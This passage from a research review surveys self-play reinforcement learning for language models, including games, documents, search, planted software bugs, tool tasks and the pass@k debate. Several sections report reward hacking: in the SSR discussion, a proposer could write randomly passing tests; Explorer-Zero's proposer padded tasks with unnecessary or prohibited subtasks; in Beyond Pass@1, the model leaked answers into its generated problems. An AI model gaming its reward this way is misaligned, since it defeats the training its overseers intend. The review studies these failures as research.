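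However, checking the answers does not equalise difficulty, and the questions written with blocking were also longer and contained more numbers. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because averages can differ by a point or two without much visible change in the questions. Two other methods hardly changed the length or vocabulary of the questions, yet led to averages of 39.4 and 37.5.

R-Quest uses a validity check, which trains the solver to answer "INVALID" when a question has no proper answer, and a repetition check, which withholds the proposer's reward if the original model judges a question to be the same type as any of eight others from the batch. Without the repetition check, the 4-billion-parameter model's best average fell by 0.6 points in maths, 0.7 in coding and 1.0 in general reasoning. Without the validity check, it fell by 1.4, 1.4 and 1.2. Over ten rounds, performance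 eventually collapsed without the validity check but declined only mildly without the repetition check. Broken questions therefore seem to contribute more to R-Zero's collapse than repeated ones do.

More variety was not always better. Comparing each question with 16 others instead of eight cut the share of the five most common types from 30.0% to 16.8% in the fourth round, but maths scores were lower in every round. If a type makes up 20% of a batch, a question of that type has about a 17% chance of passing eight comparisons and a 3% chance of passing 16. Li, Huang and colleagues suspect that the stricter check also removed harder versions of familiar problems, which the solver still needed.

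To test validity more directly, they took 1,273 questions, had GPT-5.6-Sol repair the 507 broken ones with as little change in difficulty as possible, and trained the same model on each version. The model averaged 49.9 in maths after training on the repaired set and 46.5 after training on the original. A similar test of variety would use two equally large sets of verified problems with matching solve rates, one covering a few types and the other many.

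## Problems drawn from games, documents, software and tools

An outside source can give a proposer material that it couldn't reliably invent from memory. A document contains facts, software responds to changes, and a game provides an opponent. A code interpreter is also outside the model, but it only runs what the model writes. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) imagine a person who can interact only with a Python interpreter. That person could learn every quirk of Python but couldn't gain the knowledge that programmers have built into real software.

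An outside source can also provide the answer key. The proposer can take an answer from a document that the solver never sees, or break a program that previously passed its tests.

### Games

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proposer with an opponent. One model plays both sides of noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (poker with a three-card deck) and a simple negotiation game. Each player sees its own view of the game, reasons in writing and makes a move. The rules decide the result, and a win earns 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Nobody has to write problems, because each move sets the next problem for the other player. The held-out tests are six maths benchmarks and two benchmarks of general knowledge and science, none of which involve games.

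Some roles in a game are easier than others, such as moving first in noughts and crosses. SPIRAL therefore subtracts the running average result for that game and role from each result. If the first player averages 0.3, a win counts as +0.7 and a loss as −1.3. Without this correction, the model stopped reasoning. Its responses shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its general reasoning score fell to 40%, compared with 47% with the correction.

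For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned the same models to imitate 25,000 games played by Qwen3-32B, a larger model. The table shows averages over the eight benchmarks.

| Model | Before | Imitating expert games | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
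| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The three base models gained 8 to 10.5 points, but the two models that had already been trained further gained only 2.0 and 1.4. Much of the base models' gain may therefore come from skills that any further training would have given them, such as reasoning at length and finishing with a usable answer.

Results on other games suggest the same thing. In three games outside the training set, the base model won an average of 19% of its matches against Gemini 2.0 Flash before self-play and 72% afterwards. An instruction-tuned model without SPIRAL training won 66%. At noughts and crosses, the base model won less often than a player making random moves (17.5% compared with 24.5%), so it probably lost many games by failing to give a legal move.

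The choice of games also mattered little. Training the 4-billion-parameter model on Kuhn poker alone raised its average score by 9.4 points to 43.4, compared with a gain of 10.5 points from training on all three games. Liu and colleagues argue that the games teach complementary skills in spatial, probabilistic and strategic reasoning, but adding the other two games to Kuhn poker raised the average by only 1.1 points.

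They also tested whether the opponent has to improve. Training against random moves led to collapse. Training against a fixed Mistral or Gemini model improved reasoning at first, but the gains then levelled off. The win rate against the Gemini model rose from 0% to 62.5%, while the self-play model always won about half its games against a recent version of itself. The gains against Gemini may have levelled off because the model learned tricks that worked only on that opponent. The opponent had not simply become too easy, since a 62.5% win rate still leaves a good mix of wins and losses to learn from.

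The model trained against a random opponent practised the same answer format as the others, so format practice alone does not guarantee a gain. However, its training collapsed, which makes it a poor control, because it may have lost whatever it gained from the format. A stable run rewarded only for format, like the one in the Self-Questioning experiments, would better test whether the games cause the improvement.

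The researchers also looked for reasoning habits that carried over from games to maths. They used GPT-4.1 to label 290 games and 46,792 maths solutions. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. Expected-value calculations appeared in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions. These figures are consistent with transfer, but other training could have encouraged the same habits in maths.

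### Documents and images

SPICE, from Liu and colleagues, draws its problems from 20,000 web documents about maths and general subjects. The proposer reads a passage of up to about 6,000 tokens and writes a question whose answer comes from it. The solver receives the question without the passage, and a program compares its answer with the one from the document. The held-out tests are the seven maths and four general reasoning benchmarks on which the team also reran Absolute Zero.

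The questions became harder during training. Early on, the proposer used a passage about solar eclipses to write a question about the Moon's diameter, which tests only memory. A later question described an alien moon that exactly covers its star, and the solver had to find the distance to the star. The question gave the moon's diameter and distance, but said only that the star was as wide as the Sun, without giving the Sun's diameter. The solver recalled that diameter and then worked out the distance from the proportions.

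SPICE raised the overall score of Qwen3-4B-Base by 9.1 points, Qwen3-8B-Base by 5.7, and the two OctoThinker models by 10.5 and 11.9. It beat Absolute Zero by 2.2 to 4.2 points and R-Zero by 2.4 to 5.4. It also beat training on questions from a fixed 32-billion-parameter model by 1.9 to 4.2 points.

The documents explain only part of the gain. In a separate experiment, the 4-billion-parameter model rose from 35.8 to 43.9 with documents and to 40.7 without them, so self-play without documents produced 4.9 of the 8.1 points. The proposer's reward mattered about as much, since SPICE also scored 40.7 when it kept the documents but used Absolute Zero's reward.

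Changing the documents shows how far the practice transferred:

| Documents used | Maths | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.3 | 27.9 |
| General subjects only | 44.4 | 37.0 |
| Maths only | 53.4 | 29.8 |
| Both | 50.6 | 35.0 |

Each set helped mainly in its own field. Maths documents raised the maths score by 13.1 points and the general score by 1.9, so SPICE's broad improvement seems to depend on broad documents. One of the figures for maths documents is probably wrong, because the paper lists an overall average of 43.2, while the maths and general scores imply 44.8. Lowering either score to match the listed average would not increase the gain in general reasoning.

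In SPICE, a multiple-choice question about an obscure fact that the solver cannot work out can also earn the proposer almost as much reward as a useful problem. The reward is 1 when four of the solver's eight answers are correct, 0.82 when two are, 0.37 when one is and 0.04 when none are. A solver that guesses among four options is right about a quarter of the time, which would earn the proposer about 0.68 on average.

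Images can supply facts in a similar way. In *GeoX* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the proposer sees a satellite image and writes a short program about the scene, such as one that counts ships of a given type. An image tool identifies the objects, and running the program gives the answer. The solver sees the image and attempts Absolute Zero's three tasks. Average accuracy on three benchmarks of human-designed questions rose by 5.5 points for LLaVA-1.5 and 1.9 for Qwen2.5-VL. More than half of LLaVA's gain came from questions about areas, on which its score rose from 2.7% to 40.3%. The low starting score suggests that part of the improvement came from learning how to express the answer.

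### Search engines

In SPICE the solver has to answer without looking anything up. *Dr. Zero* (Yue, Upasani and colleagues, 2026) gives both the proposer and the solver a search engine for Wikipedia. The proposer starts from a seed text, searches for related facts, and writes a question with a short answer. The question may need up to four "hops" between facts. For example, finding a film director's birthplace from the film's title takes two hops, from the film to the director and from the director to the birthplace.

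The solver sees the question and can run its own searches. It earns a reward if its answer matches the proposer's, but the proposer's answer may be wrong or ambiguous. The held-out tests are seven question-answering benchmarks, three one-hop and four multi-hop.

Scoring a proposer takes a lot of compute when every attempt involves several searches. With ordinary GRPO, the proposer would write four questions from each seed and the solver would attempt each four times, making 20 runs per seed. Dr. Zero writes one question per seed and has the solver attempt it five times, making six runs. It compares the question's reward with those of other questions that have the same number of hops.

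The main comparison is with Search-R1, an agent trained by reinforcement learning on human-written questions. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, Dr. Zero averaged 32.6% and Search-R1 32.7%. With a 7-billion-parameter model, they averaged 37.2% and 38.4%.

At the smaller size, Dr. Zero and Search-R1 tied overall, but Dr. Zero did better on one-hop questions (an average of 46.7%, against 40.8%) and worse on multi-hop questions (22.0%, against 26.6%). Self-written questions were thus enough to teach the model to look up single facts, but were less effective for teaching it to combine several.

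The untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 13.4% without search and 27.0% when given retrieved passages. Training added about 5.6 points to the second figure, which is the fairer baseline. Yue and colleagues also gave search to R-Zero and Self-Questioning, which scored 25.6% and 23.3%. Both did worse than the untrained model with retrieved passages, so Dr. Zero's large lead over them is not very informative.

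The smaller model's average rose from 30.4% in the first round to 31.9% in the second, with a smaller gain to 32.6% in the third. The larger model's average rose from 36.6% to 37.2%, then fell to 36.0%. The main result for the larger model comes from the second round, when it scored highest on the test itself.

### Software with planted bugs

SSR, the self-play method of Wei and colleagues, starts from real software projects. The proposer receives a ready-to-run project but no instructions for testing it. It works out how to run the tests, then plants a bug by deleting code or undoing an old change. Finally, it removes or weakens some of the tests that would reveal the bug.

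The solver receives the broken project and the original versions of the tests that the proposer changed. These tests specify what the repaired code must do. The solver cannot see the project's history, which could reveal the answer. After the solver submits a repair, the system restores the original test files and runs them. The held-out evaluation uses 500 software problems from SWE-bench Verified and 731 from SWE-Bench Pro, all with descriptions that people wrote in ordinary language.

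A planted bug has to pass several checks. The tests must pass on the original project, enough of them must fail after the bug is added, and weakening the tests must hide some of those failures. Each changed file must also contribute to the failures, so the system restores the files one at a time and checks that each restoration makes at least one failing test pass. If the solver fails to repair a bug, its faulty repair can become a new bug for it to fix.

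SSR gives the proposer −1 for an invalid bug, −0.8 for one that the solver always or never repairs, and otherwise

reward = 1 − 1.8s

where s is the solve rate. A bug that the solver repairs once in eight attempts earns 0.775, and one that it repairs half the time earns 0.1. When chance is taken into account, the best target is a solve rate of about 20%.

A version of Meta's Code World Model from before reinforcement learning improved by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. This is transfer to a new format, since the model had practised solving problems specified by tests, never by written bug reports.

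SSR also has one of the best controls in this field. The researchers trained the same 32-billion-parameter model with the same projects and settings, but with human-written descriptions and tests. SSR stayed ahead on both benchmarks throughout training. The standard error on SWE-bench Verified is about two points, so a lasting lead is more convincing than a small gap at the end, although successive scores from the same run are not independent evidence.

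In other experiments, training only on repairs, with bugs saved from earlier self-play, worked less well than full self-play. Training only on planting bugs made the model worse at fixing them. But scoring the proposer only on validity, ignoring the solve rate, worked almost as well as the full reward. The benefit therefore seems to come more from a changing supply of bugs than from precise control of their difficulty.

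The proposer's instructions also affected the results. When Wei and colleagues simply asked for bugs, the model often made one-line edits, such as changing a 0 to a 1. Asking it to delete substantial pieces of code gave better results, and mixing these deletions with changes from the project's history worked best.

They also describe how a very capable proposer could defeat this kind of training. If its reward is highest when the solver succeeds 20% of the time, it could write a test that passes at random 20% of the time. The proposer would then earn the highest reward whatever the solver did, and the solver would learn nothing. Requiring the test to give the same result on every run would not prevent this, because the test could calculate a seemingly random number from the solver's code. A proposer could also keep using one kind of problem whose difficulty is easy to adjust, such as multiplying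 longer and longer numbers.

AlphaZero did not have this problem because neither player could change the rules. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend basing problems on varied real projects and stopping the proposer from moving too far from its original instructions, instead of running self-play for as long as possible.

### Tools and long tasks

An agent may have to take many actions before anyone can tell whether it succeeded. In *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, Zhou, Levine and colleagues (2025) let the proposer explore a set of tools, such as those for managing orders in an online shop. The proposer then writes an instruction, a checking program, an example solution and three wrong solutions. The filter keeps the task only if the program accepts the example solution and rejects all three wrong ones. The solver sees the instruction and the tools, and learns from attempts that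 pass the check. The held-out tests are existing benchmark tasks in the same environments.

In the shop environment, only 5.2% of the tasks written by Llama-3.1-8B passed the filter. One researcher inspected attempts at these tasks and found that testing the wrong solutions had removed cases where the checking program accepted a failure. But many tasks were still impossible because their instructions left out necessary information, such as which order to return.

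Across four environments, the average success rate rose from 12.0% to 23.5%. An earlier method, PAE, in which the model also judges its own attempts, reached 12.9%. Success in web browsing rose from 16.2% to 44.9%, which accounted for more than half of the gain. A single model trained on all four environments reached 23.0%, so practice in one did not noticeably help in the others. Zhou and colleagues found that the model mostly learned details of particular tools, such as which arguments a hotel-booking function accepts.

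They also compared self-written tasks with an equal number of tasks based on hand-made examples and checked by a person. In the calculation environment, the human-checked tasks led to higher test scores with the same training settings.

*Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, October 2026) trains the proposer too and gives the solver credit for partial success. The proposer explores an environment, chooses a task and carries it out, which shows that the task is possible. It records the state of the environment at the end and after any useful subtasks. The solver starts from the same initial state but sees only the written task. A program compares the solver's changes with those the proposer recorded.

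The solver gets a reward of 1 for completing the task and otherwise a reward equal to the share of subtasks it completed. Suppose all 16 attempts at a task with two subtasks fail, but half of them complete one subtask. Rewarding only complete success would give every attempt an advantage of zero. With partial credit, the rewards are 0.5 and 0, so the attempts that completed a subtask get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1.

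This reward can also give full credit for an unfinished task. In one example from ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text, the task was to cool a plate and put it in a cabinet. The proposer had recorded only one subtask, cooling the plate. A solver that only cooled the plate would therefore earn the full reward of 1.

The proposer's reward peaks at a solve rate of one half, like R-Zero's, with a bonus of 0.3 for each subtask and each type of action. Four subtasks add 1.2 points, more than the maximum of 1 for suitable difficulty, so the proposer could increase its reward by adding unnecessary subtasks. In one example it counted logging in as a subtask, although its instructions prohibited this. But padding does not seem to have been the main effect, because rewarding subtasks increased the share of the proposer's actions that contributed to the final task.

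The tests used ALFWorld's unseen split; ScienceWorld, which simulates simple science experiments; and AppWorld, where an agent operates apps such as a music player and a to-do list. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Training | ALFWorld, 4B model | ScienceWorld, 4B model | AppWorld, 30B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 | 7.0 | 25.2 |
| R-Zero | 24.3 | 24.8 | 47.3 |
| Self-Challenging | 66.4 | 35.7 | 51.9 |
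| Explorer-Zero | 85.1 | 42.9 | 59.7 |
| Human-written tasks | 95.7 | 49.6 | 62.7 |
| Explorer-Zero, then human-written tasks | 98.6 | 63.3 | 69.2 |

Explorer-Zero beat both other self-play methods, but training on human-written tasks gave better results, and combining Explorer-Zero with human-written tasks gave the best. However, the combined runs had 200 steps of self-play before the same 150 steps on human-written tasks, so some of their advantage may come from the extra training.

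Exploration was especially important in ScienceWorld. When the proposer wrote tasks without exploring, and a majority vote over the solver's final states replaced the recorded answer, the score fell to 4.8%, below the untrained model's score. With exploration and recorded final states, it reached 24.7%, and adding subtasks raised it to 42.9%. Adding subtasks changes both the tasks and the solver's reward, so this last gain doesn't show how much partial credit contributed by itself.

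### Gains by distance of transfer

The table lists the main results from the nearest kind of transfer to the farthest. Scores are percentages or benchmark averages, and gains are in points.

| Distance | Method and model | Test | Before | After | Gain | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing tasks in the same environment | Self-Challenging, Llama-3.1-8B | Four tool environments | 12.0 | 23.5 | 11.5 | PAE: 12.9 |
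| Existing tasks in the same environment | Explorer-Zero, Qwen3-4B | ALFWorld, unseen | 17.1 | 85.1 | 67.9 | Human-written tasks: 95.7 |
| Existing tasks in the same environment | Explorer-Zero, Qwen3-4B | ScienceWorld | 7.0 | 42.9 | 35.9 | Human-written tasks: 49.6 |
| Existing tasks in the same environment | Explorer-Zero, Qwen3-30B | AppWorld | 25.2 | 59.7 | 34.5 | Human-written tasks: 62.7 |
| Human-written questions of the same kind | Dr. Zero, Qwen2.5-3B | Seven search benchmarks | 27.0 | 32.6 | 5.6 | Search-R1: 32.7 |
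| Human-written questions of the same kind | Dr. Zero, Qwen2.5-7B | Seven search benchmarks | 30.4 | 37.2 | 6.8 | Search-R1: 38.4 |
| Human-designed questions about images | GeoX, LLaVA-1.5 | Three image benchmarks | 35.6 | 41.1 | 5.5 | None matched |
| New format | SSR, Code World Model | SWE-bench Verified | – | – | 10.4 | Human-written issues: lower throughout |
| New format | SSR, Code World Model | SWE-Bench Pro | – | – | 7.8 | Human-written issues: lower throughout |
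| Exam questions after practice on documents | SPICE, Qwen3-4B | Maths and general reasoning | 35.8 | 44.9 | 9.1 | Fixed 32B proposer: 43.0 |
| Another field | SPIRAL, Qwen3-4B | Maths and general reasoning | 34.0 | 44.5 | 10.5 | Imitating expert games: 39.7 |
| Another field | SPIRAL, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Maths and general reasoning | 23.9 | 25.9 | 2.0 | Imitating expert games: 25.0 |

The tests and starting scores differ too much to rank the gains by size. If the results were ordered by how far the test tasks are from the training problems, Absolute Zero's transfer from code to maths would be among the furthest, along with SPIRAL's, and ANCORA's transfer between sets of verified programs would be among the closest.

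SSR comes closest to a comparison at equal compute, since it and its human-data baseline both trained for 150 steps, or roughly 2.5 billion tokens. The Self-Challenging and PAE comparisons used equal numbers of tasks and attempts, but didn't count the compute used to write the tasks. For Self-Challenging, writing them took between 8 and 32 hours per environment on eight GPUs.

The other comparisons are less controlled. SPICE and its rivals ran on the same training infrastructure, SPIRAL and Explorer-Zero started from the same models as their baselines, and Dr. Zero used the same search engine as Search-R1, but none of this ensures equal compute. GeoX's gains are measured only against the starting model, as are those in the summary of *Agent0*, a self-play method that gives the solver external tools. Agent0 improved Qwen3-8B-Base by 18% in maths and 24% in general reasoning, but this comparison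 can't separate the effect of self-written problems from that of the tools or of extra training.

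## New capability or better sampling

Most of the gains so far are in accuracy on a single attempt, which can rise without the model becoming able to solve anything new. To look for new capability, researchers give the original and trained models many attempts at the same problems and compare how many problems each solves at least once.

### Estimating pass@k

The direct way to estimate pass@100 is to sample 100 answers and see whether any is correct, but a single yes or no per problem is a noisy measure. Researchers instead sample a larger number of answers, n, count the correct ones, c, and calculate

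pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, so the fraction is the share of all sets of k answers that contain no correct one. If two of ten answers are correct, 56 of the 252 sets of five contain no correct answer, so the estimate of pass@5 is 0.78. This estimate is unbiased, meaning it equals the true value on average. Using the observed solve rate of 20% as p in 1 − (1−p)^k gives 0.67, and this method underestimates pass@k on average.

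Suppose a test has two problems, A and B, and each model answers both of them 200 times:

| Model | Correct on A | Correct on B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 4 | 16% | 97% |
| After training | 180 | 0 | 45% | 50% |

On a single attempt, the trained model's success rate is almost three times the starting model's. With 100 attempts, both models are almost certain to solve A. Four of the starting model's 200 answers to B are correct, and a random 100 of those answers would include at least one correct one 94% of the time. The trained model's estimated chance of solving B is zero. The starting model is already slightly ahead with six attempts (k = 6).

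### From crossing curves to sharpening

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this crossing the central evidence in the debate. They compared models before and after RLVR on human-written problems in mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models scored higher at small k, but the starting models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On the maths benchmark Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter starting model was about nine points ahead at k = 128. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

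When both had many attempts, the trained models solved fewer problems than their starting models. They should have solved more if training had taught them to solve new problems. Nearly all the AIME 2024 problems that a trained model solved were ones its starting model could also solve. Yue and colleagues also found that the starting model assigned the trained model's solutions about the same probability as its own more typical solutions. They concluded that RLVR only makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce. By contrast, a model that had learned from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its starting model at every number of attempts tested.

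The probability test is weak evidence because it covered only two problems, with 16 solutions from each model. A crossing also shows only that the trained model solves fewer problems than the base model at large k. The trained model may still solve some problems that the base model can't. In *Flat-RLVR* (2026), the model trained with GRPO could no longer solve 6.3% of the problems that the base model could solve, but it newly solved 5.4%.

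Other work supports sharpening without relying on crossings. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) cites an experiment by Karan and Du, who matched the performance of RLVR without further training by resampling a base model's answers to favour those the model gave high probability. It also cites Venhoff and colleagues, who found that base models already have patterns of internal activity associated with reasoning. Further training seems to teach a model when to use them.

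### Which crossings are real

*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) tests whether the published crossings could be due to chance. The estimates for neighbouring values of k reuse the same answers, so separate error bars for each k can't establish that two curves cross. Yang instead calculated a confidence band for the difference between the curves across the whole range of k, and accepted a crossing only if the trained model was clearly ahead at one k and clearly behind at a larger one.

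Yue and colleagues used four models from SimpleRL-Zoo as evidence. In Yang's rerun, the scores of all four appeared to cross those of their starting models between k = 25 and k = 74. However, one passed the statistical test narrowly and the other three failed. After a correction for the number of models tested, none passed.

The maximum answer length also affects the result, because an answer that runs out of space counts as wrong. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model, ran out of space in 12.2% of its attempts, compared with 30.6% for its starting model. There was no crossing at that limit, but a statistically supported one appeared at 32,000 tokens, which removed most of the starting model's handicap.

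Yang then collected 1,060 competition problems that did not overlap with DeepScaleR's training set and tested four models at the longer limit, with 128 attempts per problem:

| Trained model | Change in pass@1 (points) | Change in pass@128 (points) | Supported crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | yes |
| AceReason-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | no |
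| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | no |

Crossings therefore occur, but not in every model, and the losses at large k are small compared with the gains on a single attempt and come from very few problems. The starting model solved 33 problems at least once that ProRL never solved, and ProRL solved 11 that the starting model never did. Most hard problems became easier. Training can affect problems of the same initial difficulty very differently. The starting model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts, while ProRL solved one 105 times and the other never.

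On problems they could no longer solve, DeepScaleR and ProRL usually finished their answers but kept giving the same wrong one. The most common wrong answer accounted for more than half of all attempts. Yang gave ProRL the opening of a correct solution to nine such problems, and even with the first 4,096 tokens it finished correctly only 17% of the time. These repeated errors resemble the unanimous mistakes that majority voting can cause, but these models were trained on true answers.

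Yang also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model in several ways and measured pass@k up to k = 4,096 on 3,000 new problems. Four versions trained with GRPO fell behind the starting model at around k = 200 and ended 10 to 17 problems behind. A version that learned from written solutions stayed ahead throughout and finished 24 problems ahead, although it gained only half as much at k = 1. This agrees with Yue and colleagues' contrast between RLVR and learning from a stronger model's solutions. The runs lasted only 100 to 132 updates, so they don't show what much longer training would do.

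### Absolute Zero with many attempts

All of these models trained on existing problems. Chae and colleagues applied the same test to Absolute Zero, using its 3- and 7-billion-parameter coder models on two coding benchmarks and AIME. The trained models did better than the starting models at small k and worse at large k, but the difference at large k was not statistically significant. Chae and colleagues suggest that self-play preserves the starting model's abilities better than ordinary RLVR does, perhaps because the proposer supplies varied problems.

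That suggestion goes beyond the evidence. By Yang's test, most of the crossings in ordinary RLVR are not significant either, and small losses are hard to detect. In one of Yang's comparisons, 1,000 problems with 256 attempts each gave only a 21% chance of detecting the estimated loss. The two coding benchmarks together have about half as many problems, and AIME has far fewer. The result is compatible with no loss and with a loss as large as in ordinary RLVR. But it provides no evidence that writing its own problems helped the model solve problems it could not solve before.

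Self-play also narrowed the models' outputs, as RLVR usually does. Entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads probability over possible next tokens, fell during training. In the 3-billion-parameter model, it fell less when the proposer role was not trained. Chae and colleagues think this is because training both roles doubles the pressure on the shared network to narrow its outputs.

### The support argument

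Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, give a theoretical reason to expect only sharpening. A model's support is the set of answers to which it gives a probability above zero. Their argument, which considers correct answers only, rests on three premises:

1. The model learns only from answers that it samples itself.
2. An update raises or lowers the probabilities of sampled answers, so an answer with a probability of zero is never sampled and stays at zero.
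3. Training starts from the base model.

The trained model can therefore produce only outputs that the base model already gives a nonzero probability. If the base model gives zero probability to every correct answer to a problem, no amount of this training will enable it to solve that problem. As k grows without limit, the trained model's pass@k can't exceed the base model's.

Chae and colleagues extend the argument to Absolute Zero. The proposer changes which problems the solver sees, but the solver still learns only from its own attempts. So the set of answers it has any chance of producing for a given problem can't grow, whoever wrote the practice problems.

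The theorem's conclusion follows from its premises, but it rules out almost nothing for real language models. The softmax, the last step in computing a model's output, gives every possible token a probability above zero. Every finite string therefore has some probability, so the base model's support already contains every correct proof that fits within the length limit.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and replace zero with a small threshold, such as 1 in 10,000, below which training is unlikely to find an answer. They then derive a limit on how probable such an answer can become after an update. Without any added exploration, the limit is

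e^β × (τ + √(2δ))

where β sets the strength of the reward, τ is a small threshold, and δ limits how far the model had moved from the base model before the update. The distance is the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. However, this limit is loose. If δ is only 0.01, the square root is already 0.14, so the formula allows an answer that started below 1 in 10,000 to reach a probability of at least 14%. Some training methods, including DAPO, also drop the penalty that keeps δ small.

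### What training can find

In practice, the sampling budget limits which solutions a model can find. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem on each of 1,000 occasions. If its chance of solving the problem on each attempt stays at 1 in 10,000, it has an 80% chance of succeeding at least once. If the chance is one in a billion, that falls to about 0.002%. Both solutions are in the model's support, but training is likely to find only the first.

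A model can also become more likely to solve a problem before it has ever solved it. The support argument treats each problem separately, but a neural network uses the same parameters for all of them, so practice on one problem can help it solve another. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) illustrates this with a problem that takes five steps. If the model gets each step right 30% of the time, it solves the problem 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, of the time. If practice raises the success rate of each step to 70%, it solves the problem 0.7⁵, or 17%, of the time.

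The effect is stronger for longer problems. With ten steps, the same improvement raises pass@256 from 0.15% to 99.9%, assuming the steps are independent. The model could already do each step some of the time, but it can now solve a problem that was out of reach in practice. A self-generated curriculum could add capability in this way even if every update only sharpens. The paper also describes the opposite effect, in which a model improves on common kinds of problem but loses the ability to solve rarer ones.

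Measurements by Wu and colleagues suggest that existing models lose the ability to solve more problems than they gain. They gave most models 8,192 attempts at each maths problem and 2,048 at each problem in other fields, such as science and coding. Across all the benchmarks, ProRL still solved 2,400 of the problems its starting model had solved, but it lost 163 and gained 36 that the starting model had not solved. The 7-billion-parameter AceReason model lost 56 and gained 28. Every model they compared lost more than it gained overall, although none trained on a self-generated curriculum.

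### Cases of apparent new capability

ProRL is nevertheless one of the main examples cited for new capability. In 2025, Liu, Diao and colleagues trained it with RLVR for an unusually long time on varied subjects, and argued that this extended the range of problems the model could solve. The clearest gains were on puzzles from Reasoning Gym, where its starting model was weak. Wu and colleagues found that the starting model had often lost marks for formatting, for example by leaving out spaces between digits. They made the checker more lenient and still found gains on some tasks, including graph colouring. Long training can therefore extend a model's range on some tasks and reduce it on others. ProRL was also trained on Reasoning Gym problems, so these gains are the nearest kind of transfer.

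*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence of new capability with a benchmark called DELTA. One of its tasks comes from *Manufactoria*, a 2010 computer game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a programming language for the game and wrote new puzzles, so the model could not have seen either before. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept a robot only if its tape contains a given sequence of colours.

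A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts each. With 100 test puzzles, that is 12,800 failures in a row, so its average solve rate was almost certainly below 0.03%. Ordinary GRPO made no progress because no attempt earned a reward. Sun and colleagues therefore trained the model in two stages:

1. For about 100 steps, the reward was the fraction of a puzzle's test cases that the program passed. This partial credit gave the model something to learn from, but it still almost never passed every test.
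2. The reward then changed to 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. For about 450 steps, the model succeeded in less than 1% of its attempts. Its success rate then rose suddenly, and it eventually solved nearly all the held-out puzzles.

This is new capability in any practical sense. It doesn't contradict the support argument, because the initial probability was tiny but not zero. A proposer's easier problems might serve the same purpose as the partial credit, as SOAR's did for maths problems that its solver had failed 128 times. But people designed the puzzles and tests in DELTA, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can find such a path by itself.

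The new skills only partly carried over. In other DELTA tasks, the model writes a program that simulates a bouncing ball. Models trained with reinforcement learning did fairly well on harder versions of familiar simulations and on combinations of skills they had practised separately, such as a rotating ball in a rotating box. They did poorly when a problem needed a different kind of solution, such as when special starting conditions make the ball repeat the same path forever.

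*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) used pass@k to find problems at the edge of a model's ability, gave the model guidance from a teacher on those problems, and then applied reinforcement learning. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models. This shows that training can take a model past its starting limits, but the teacher may have supplied the new methods, so the result is consistent with the view that RLVR alone mostly makes a model more likely to sample solutions it could already produce.

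### Rewriting problems to keep answers varied

*Beyond Pass@1* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025), from the same group as *SwS*, reports the most relevant positive result for self-written problems. It argues that pass@k stalls because a model trained repeatedly on the same problems learns to repeat a few successful solutions. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers added 36,000 reworded problems to a set of 12,000 and replaced the reworded ones after 300 steps. The added problems slowed the fall in entropy. After the replacement, entropy began to rise and pass@32 improved.

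Their main method, variational problem synthesis, has the model do the rewriting itself:

1. The model attempts human-written problems with known answers, and the method selects those with a low but non-zero solve rate.
2. The model reads one of its own correct solutions and writes new problems that the solution would fit. They may look quite different, but they should have the same answer as the original.
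3. The model attempts the new problems, and the original answer serves as the key.
4. The model trains on solving both kinds of problem and on writing the new ones.

The method therefore doesn't need a stronger model or a majority vote to supply an answer. At first, the proposer earned a reward if the solver reached the original answer at least once. The model exploited this by putting heavy hints, or even the answer itself, into the new problems. Liang and colleagues then rewarded only problems with a moderate solve rate, which excluded problems that gave the answer away and problems for which the solver never reached the original answer. A new problem whose true answer had changed could still pass if the solver sometimes reached the old answer by mistake.

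With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, pass@32 rose by 18.3 points on AIME 2024 and 22.8 points on AIME 2025, while standard RLVR brought little improvement. That is about six or seven more problems solved on each 30-problem test, a large difference even for such small tests. Across all experiments, with models from 3 to 32 billion parameters, the average advantage over standard RLVR was about three points.

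These results are good evidence that self-written variants can slow the loss of range that ordinary RLVR causes. They are weaker evidence of new capability, because many crossings appear only beyond k = 32. The method starts from human-written problems with reliable answers, so the results do not show that Absolute Zero or R-Zero would have the same benefit.

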